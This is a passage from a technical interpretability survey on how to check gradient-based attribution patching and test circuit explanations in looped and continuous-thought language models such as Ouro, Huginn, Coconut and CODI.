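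Slopes above 1 cause the opposite error. A slope of 1.5 at every step makes the estimate about 11 times as large after six steps, while normalization keeps the model's actual vectors from growing without limit. Smaller errors can also compound. If every slope along a path is 10% too high, the estimate is 77% too high after six steps and 4.6 times the correct value after sixteen. In practice, some slopes will be too high and others too low, so the errors should partly cancel.

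It is unclear whether real loops behave like the stored number. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a hidden state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter as large as its first ones. By this measure, 98–100% of states settled in Huginn, 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B, and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

When the state settles, the loop could be storing a value, as in the example, or repeatedly calculating the same value from the question. If it is recalculating, the effect of an early patch does fade, so a tiny estimate is correct. Huginn is probably closer to this case, since it continually recomputes its answer from the re-injected question. We can't tell from the gradient alone which of the two Ouro does.

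Some evidence also suggests that Ouro's response to large changes isn't proportional. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests, noise as large as the starting vector left the answers intact, noise twice that size made the model misread requests, and the strongest noise broke its output. A linear estimate would predict that the effect grows steadily with the noise. But an answer can stay the same while its logit falls steadily, so these results don't show exactly how nonlinear the response is.

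### Averaged slopes between loops

The Jacobian lens tests how far linear maps can carry information through a looped model. Wang and Reid calculated the Jacobian from an earlier layer to a later one on 1,000 passages of text and averaged the results:

J = average of (∂h_later / ∂h_earlier)

Multiplying an earlier vector by J, the averaged linear map, predicts what that vector contributes to the later one. If a concept is present in both vectors but missing from the prediction, J did not preserve it.

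Wang and Reid tracked the concept "Italy" in a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The question doesn't mention Italy, but they could decode it in the middle layers of Ouro-2.6B's second and third loops. The averaged map carried the Italy signal from the middle of a loop to the end of the same loop, but not from loop two to loop three. There, the predicted signal was about a tenth of its actual strength and no stronger than the signal for unrelated concepts.

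Distance doesn't fully explain the failure. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, an averaged map carried the concept of Italy across 39 layers, while the maps between Ouro's loops covered 32 to 60 layers. The vectors Ouro's maps predicted were also more similar overall to the actual later vectors than Qwen's were. Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which makes the end of every loop readable as words. The next loop then has to convert this state back into the form it uses for further calculation, and the averaged map doesn't capture that nonlinear step. This result comes from one concept in one question, so it may not hold for everything Ouro passes between loops.

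In Huginn, the averaged maps worked over about two iterations. When the model was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid could decode "Tokyo" with maps to several target iterations, but only from states one or two iterations before each target. Concepts can stay readable through nearly all of Huginn's iterations, so this short range is a limit of the maps and doesn't show that the model had lost Tokyo.

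Attribution patching uses each prompt's own gradient rather than averaged maps, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a path has two connections, both with a slope of 2 on one prompt and −2 on another. The slope of the whole path is the product of the two, which is 4 on both prompts. If we average each connection over the prompts first, both averages are zero, and so is the estimate for the path.

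Wang and Reid found that, over long distances, slopes cancel when averaged because they point in different directions for different prompts. The failure of an averaged map at Ouro's loop boundary therefore doesn't mean that attribution patching would fail there, since it uses each prompt's own gradient. Attribution patching might still fail, because that gradient is exact only for very small changes.

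They also measured how much is lost by averaging before multiplying. They divided a long route in two, multiplied the averaged Jacobians of the two halves, and compared the product with the averaged Jacobian of the whole route. The cosine similarity was 0.94–1.00 when they divided Ouro's routes at the end of a loop, but only 0.25–0.84 for Huginn. The Jacobians of different parts of Huginn evidently vary together across prompts, so to estimate a path through Huginn, we should multiply them separately for each prompt and average only the final estimates.

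Huginn's averaged slopes agree with exact interventions in one respect. The slopes from the re-injected question were about equally large however many iterations separated the source from the target, while those from a state in the middle of the loop nearly vanished within four or five iterations. Replacing the question late in the loop changes Huginn's answer, as we saw earlier, so the gradients correctly identify the question as the source of influence here.

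### High-gradient directions in continuous thoughts

For Coconut and CODI, the closest evidence is an experiment that Aswal and colleagues ran to test whether high-gradient directions are the ones that matter for the answer. For each thought position, they collected the gradients of the loss over many problems and found a small set of directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. They then changed only the part of the thought h that lies along these directions:

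new h = h + (α − 1) · (part of h along the high-gradient directions)

Setting α to 0 removes this part, and setting α to 100 multiplies it by 100. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, removing the high-gradient directions lowered the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and both control models built on GPT-2, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore use the part of the thoughts that lies along the high-gradient directions. But strongly amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as strongly amplifying high-gradient ones.

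The second result is less surprising than it sounds. A vector's component along even eight random directions out of GPT-2's 768 would be about a tenth as long as the vector itself. Making this component a hundred times as large adds a vector about ten times as long as the whole thought. That far from the thought's normal values, the gradient at the original point is a poor predictor of the change's effect.

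On ProsQA, by contrast, removing the high-gradient directions didn't lower accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did, in both Coconut and the placeholder model. So the high gradients marked the route mentioned earlier, which leads to the answer but is little used.

This experiment doesn't show how well attribution patching works in these models, because Aswal and colleagues pooled the gradients from many problems and never compared an estimate with an exact patch. The removal test may also be confounded. The two sets had equal numbers of directions, but the high-gradient set may have contained a larger share of each thought, in which case removing it was a bigger change. A stronger control would use random directions chosen to remove the same length from each thought.

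The high-gradient directions can also change from one thought to the next. In CODI, they changed a lot between neighbouring thoughts on arithmetic, so we shouldn't use gradients from one thought to estimate the effects of patching another. In Huginn, by contrast, averaged Jacobians from different iterations were almost identical when the distance to the target was the same.

### Checking estimates on a sample of connections

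No published study appears to have compared gradient estimates with exhaustive path patching in a latent reasoning model. Olszowiec and colleagues list methods for studying loop iterations, but they don't include attribution patching.

Comparing gradient estimates with exact patching would be practical for Coconut or CODI. Patching all 3,024 cache connections in a GPT-2-sized model for 50 pairs of prompts takes 151,200 runs, or about four hours at ten runs per second.

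In larger graphs we have to check a sample. It should include connections with low scores, since these are where the misses are. We should also group the connections by how many latent steps they span, because agreement over short spans may not continue over long ones. The pairs of heads at one position in Ouro-1.4B form four groups:

| Receiver is in | Pairs of heads |
|---|---|
| the same loop as the sender | 282,624 |
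| the next loop | 442,368 |
| the loop after that | 294,912 |
| three loops later | 147,456 |

For each pair of prompts, we could then

1. estimate the effects of all the connections from gradients;
2. exactly patch the 100 connections with the highest scores in each group, ignoring their signs;
3. exactly patch another 300 in each group, chosen at random from the rest;
4. compare the estimates with the exact effects in each group separately.

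This takes 1,600 patched runs per pair of prompts instead of more than a million. For 50 pairs, it would take a little over two hours at ten runs per second.

The difference between the estimate and the exact patch is approximation error only if both measure the same thing. For edge attribution patching, the exact patch must therefore let everything after the receiver respond, and the gradient must come from the run we patch.

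For each group, we should report the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects to compare their order, and the typical ratio of estimated to exact effect to compare their size. A sign error is a connection that helps according to the estimate but hurts according to the exact patch, or the reverse. It makes sense to count sign errors only for connections with a noticeable exact effect, such as 5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, since signs are mostly noise below that. Misses are connections above the same threshold that the estimates did not rank in the top 100.

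Results for the random and high-scoring connections need to be reported separately. The top 100 make up a quarter of the sample but only a tiny fraction of the full group, so a single correlation for all 400 wouldn't describe that group.

A random sample also can't rule out rare misses. If none of the 300 random connections has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rest do. In the largest group, that still allows for more than 4,000 missed connections, and a circuit may have only a few dozen connections. We can improve our chances of finding misses by adding low-scoring connections whose estimates are likely to be wrong, such as those into queries and keys where the attention weights are close to 0 or 1. These should form a separate, third part of the sample, because they aren't representative of the group.

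Kramár and colleagues describe a more efficient test for misses. They set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the others together. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. Every run provides information about all the remaining components. The test gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect.

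Kramár and colleagues used this test only on components, but we could also apply it to connections. The test assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up. This assumption fails if several thoughts hold copies of the same value, but the test may then detect an effect that disappears when we patch the copies one at a time.

When an estimate and an exact patch disagree, a series of partial patches can help find why. We move the signal 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of the way to its new value and compare each effect with the same fraction of the estimate. A disagreement at 1% points to a bug or a rounding error. If the two agree at small fractions but not at larger ones, the model's response is nonlinear. In that case, we can still use the estimates for groups where they agree well with exact patches, and patch whole latent steps exactly to look for effects over longer spans.

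## Testing a set of paths as an explanation

Exact patching has no approximation error, but a list of exact path effects can still be misleading, because the effect of one path may depend on what the others carry. Suppose two paths, a and b, bring the same information to an answer score y:

y = min(1, a + b)

Both paths carry 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If we corrupt either path alone in the clean run, y stays at 1, so neither path seems to matter. If we corrupt both, y falls to 0. If we restore either path alone in the corrupted run, y rises to 1, so each path seems to account for the whole effect.

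The pattern reverses when the answer needs both paths, as in y = a · b or the earlier example with y = z₃ · z₁. The separate effects add up to the total only if y is something like the average of the two:

| Answer score | Effect of corrupting a | Effect of restoring a | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a · b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction in the last column as

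y(clean) − y(only a corrupted) − y(only b corrupted) + y(both corrupted)

The effect of corrupting a path always equals the effect of restoring it plus this interaction. If the two effects differ, the path interacts with the rest of the model, but the difference doesn't identify which part.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. Searches that corrupt one connection at a time can miss parts of an OR gate, and searches that restore one at a time can miss parts of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and compare the results. If only the corrupting search finds a connection, it probably belongs to an AND gate, and if only the restoring search finds it, it probably belongs to an OR gate.

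Interactions can be large in real models. In GPT-2 small, restoring one of the heads that write "Mary" raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowers it by only 0.29. When the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names, the two ways of ranking GPT-2's heads have a rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation rises to 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, because interactions tend to shrink as the two runs become more alike.

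The copies of s₂ in Liang and Pan's model could produce the same misleading zeros. In the earlier made-up example, no copy gets more than 30% of the answer position's attention, so corrupting any one of them would change nothing, and all six direct paths would have an effect of zero. Thoughts one and two, with 30% each, are the only pair that would give the corrupted value a majority if both were corrupted.

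This model is small enough that we can find such pairs by exhaustive search. The answer position reads from six thoughts, which gives 64 combinations of reads. Testing all of them on 200 prompt pairs takes 12,800 runs, or about 21 minutes at ten runs per second.

### Backup paths

A patch can have a small effect because copies of the information already existed before it, or because later components compensate for the change, which is called backup behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that write the name in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They measured every head's direct effect again and found eight backup heads. They suspect that dropout causes this behaviour, because it randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so encourages the model to work without them.

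In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main heads raised the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had made up for some of the loss.

Three of the eight heads, though, seem to work alongside the main heads all the time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that each one's effect is about the same whether or not the main heads are working. When the main heads aren't working, another head's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that normally works against the right answer starts to help.

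Path patching prevents some of this compensation. If we corrupt the direct path from thought two to the answer and freeze thoughts three to six, those thoughts can't change to compensate. Later layers at the answer position still can, and freezing doesn't remove copies that already exist. If we regenerate the later thoughts instead, any of them might compensate. A direct effect larger than the total effect suggests that they do.

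### Searching for components that interact

Gong and colleagues search for backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing a known group of heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the first example above, corrupting b has no effect while a is intact and an effect of 1 once a is removed, so b would rank high.

In GPT-2, this method ranked a known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for attribution patching with GradDrop. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads they remove. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with how much that head repaired the damage in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

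This method needs a known group to remove first. JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* in October 2026, doesn't. As described earlier, it patches sampled sets of heads and gradually favours the influential ones. The earlier comparison of exact and gradient rankings also included JuntaLearner and a third score, specificity, which is the damage to the intended task minus the average damage to other tasks:

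| How the heads were ranked | Behaviour lost | Behaviour kept | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| exact effect of each head, with its sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| one gradient, with its sign | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was hardly better than exact patching of one head at a time. The tuned results are probably too optimistic, because each is the best result from many settings, chosen by the same score shown in the table.

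JuntaLearner's main practical gain was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the slowest task for that model, training took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

Starting with large sets and shrinking them worked better than training on single heads throughout. Holding all later components fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only specificity in Qwen3, so it was less useful than the GPT-2 example might suggest.

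JuntaLearner might be worth trying on the 1,536 head nodes at one position in Ouro-1.4B, since Llama-3.1-8B has a similar number of heads. Testing combinations directly is simpler for connections between six whole thoughts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once we have a set of paths, which researchers call a circuit, we need to test whether it explains the behaviour as a whole. Wang and colleagues define three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average score, and F(C) is its score when only circuit C carries clean signals. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit after we also corrupt the parts in K.

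- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some K for which corrupting v as well makes a clear difference to the circuit's score.

In the example with min(1, a + b), the circuit {a} is faithful, because y stays at 1 when we corrupt b. It is not complete, because if we remove K = {a}, the circuit scores 0 while the full model still scores 1 through b. The circuit {a, b} is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either path changes y once the other is gone.

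Testing every subset is often impractical, so a good start is to replace everything outside the circuit and then everything inside it. For a circuit made of connections in a six-thought model, we would

1. run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all keys, values and fed-back vectors;
2. process the clean prompt again, one thought at a time, using newly computed signals along connections in the circuit and corrupted ones along all the others;
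3. compute the answer in the same way and check how much of the clean score remains;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 with the roles exchanged, using corrupted signals inside the circuit and newly computed ones outside it.

The signals inside the circuit have to be recomputed because a saved clean vector from thought four also contains information that arrived through connections outside the circuit. Connections from the question must also be limited to those in the circuit. If every thought could read the whole clean question, each might compute s₂ independently, and almost any circuit would look faithful.

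A good circuit scores high on the first test and low on the second. Neither test is enough alone:

| Answer score | Circuit | y with everything outside corrupted | y with everything inside corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | a | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a · b | a | 0 | 0 |
| a · b | a and b | 1 | 0 |

(Some papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, use "completeness" for the second test alone. By that definition, {a} is complete when the answer needs both paths.)

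A set of connections includes every path those connections can form. Suppose the explanation consists of the paths two → four → five → answer and three → four → answer. The same connections also allow three → four → five → answer. To exclude that path, we would have to compute thought four separately for each path in the explanation.

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer, came even closer to the full model's score, but removing random parts of it quickly showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed this test when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they picked heads one at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model, they found subsets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

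A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so its completeness had to be tested on a sample of them. A circuit of six connections between thoughts has only 64 subsets, so we can check its completeness exactly with 128 runs per pair of prompts.

The effect of the parts outside a circuit can also reverse when the circuit is corrupted. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that for 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, corrupting all 144 heads in GPT-2 does less damage than corrupting only the 26 in the circuit. Corrupting the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. We therefore can't assume that a group of paths always helps or always hurts.

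### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same GPT-2 circuit again with small changes in method:

| Change in method | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| replace connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test distinguishes token positions |
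| use values from one other prompt instead of an average | lower |
| ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | lower |
| calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's output does. This can happen if the test removes heads that push the output away from the right name.

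Even the order of averaging and dividing can matter a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit keeps 98% of the full model's average. If we first calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average to more than 500%.

The replacement value can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its signal with zero breaks the program, while replacing it with the signal from another prompt changes nothing. The connection belongs in the circuit only if we count this fixed information as part of the task. The same choice applies to continuous thoughts if they carry a signal that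 is the same for every problem.

Later studies found similar problems with other choices. *Slaying the Hydra* compares two rankings of heads in Qwen3. The first recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second needs larger circuits and then overshoots the model's normal score. The second ranking does better on two standard summary scores, but the first does better on a third score that gives more weight to small circuits.

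Gong and colleagues found that a single completeness score can be better for the wrong heads. They added eight heads to an incomplete circuit and compared how the circuit and the model responded when the main heads were removed. Adding the heads whose effects had grown most reduced the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding those with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18. But the change in the model's output from removing this second group was much less similar to the change from removing the known backup heads.

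### Prompts that use different paths

An average can make two mechanisms look the same. If a model uses path a on half the prompts and path b on the other half, corrupting either path lowers the average score by half, as it would if both paths contributed equally on every prompt. The scores for individual prompts differ, because each path's effect is either 1 or 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

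Overshooting on some prompts can also hide failures on others when scores are averaged. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the GPT-2 circuit varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

For latent arithmetic, it makes sense to report the share of problems on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, along with the spread of the scores. We can also group problems by properties that might affect the route, such as whether x₃ shares a factor with 50. If we chose the groups after seeing the results, we should test them on new problems.

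### States the model would not reach by itself

Patching can create unnatural hidden states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods move real models' vectors away from their natural range.

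Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. For example, changing the output vector of CODI's sixth thought cannot affect the answer. But an unnatural vector can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. The patch may then produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason, or cause changes that appear only on other inputs.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with an extra training loss that keeps patched vectors close to natural ones. They developed this loss for methods that learn which part of a vector to swap, so it doesn't directly apply to path patching. We can still measure how far each recomputed thought is from the nearest thoughts on ordinary prompts, and compare this with the usual distance between ordinary thoughts. A large distance is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a milder replacement, though it doesn't prove that the result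 is wrong.

### Several explanations for the same results

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed a test that swaps internal values and checks whether the network and the algorithm respond the same way.

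These networks were tiny, and the circuit test measured only faithfulness. A completeness test might rule out some of the circuits, as it rules out {a} and {b} in the min(1, a + b) example. But it would show little about what the paths carry, because completeness concerns which paths a model uses.

To distinguish between the explanations, we need inputs on which they predict different answers. In the two-hop sum with inputs 7, 3 and 4, suppose we replace the signal along one path with the signal from the donor inputs 21, 1 and 4. Both sets of inputs give s₂ = 22 and the answer 39.

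| If the path carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| s₂ | 39 |
| x₁ only, with x₂ coming from elsewhere | 7 |
| x₂ only, with x₁ coming from elsewhere | 33 |

This test still can't distinguish a path that carries s₂ from one that carries both x₁ and x₂. An answer not in the table could mean that the mixed vectors disrupted the calculation.

An explanation should also predict how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeats the right name too. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

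### What a report on latent-step paths should include

Researchers should report results for joint patches as well as single ones. If they claim that a path doesn't matter, they should show that this remains true when likely copies and backups are corrupted too. They should also report both tests of the whole circuit, along with the replacement value, the output measure, the frozen steps and the order of averaging, so that others can repeat the tests.

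Researchers should choose the paths on one set of prompts and test them on another. A circuit chosen as the best of many candidates on 200 prompts will usually score better on those prompts than on new ones. For arithmetic, the new prompts should include some values of s₂ that were not used to choose the paths.

Random circuits of the same size show how much of the score almost any set of paths would get. There are 230,230 ways to choose six of the 26 connections among six thoughts and the answer, so sampling a few hundred is easy. Each sample should include at least one complete path from the question to the answer, since otherwise it would fail automatically. One random set isn't enough. When Gong and colleagues froze eight random heads after removing the main ones, the loss was 0.27 ± 0.37, compared with 0.90 ± 0.07 for the heads their method selected.

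The same tests should be run on a model trained without the recurrence. For Coconut, Aswal and colleagues' placeholder model is a suitable control because it has the same 21 cache connections but not the five fed-back vectors. If a circuit of cache connections scores equally well in both models, the result isn't evidence that Coconut's feedback created that circuit.

For a looped model, a comparable control would have the same number of unrolled layers, each with its own weights. Training such a control is practical for the small models that follow arrows around a cycle, which unroll to 32 layers. For Ouro-2.6B, it would mean training a 192-layer model with four times as many layer weights.
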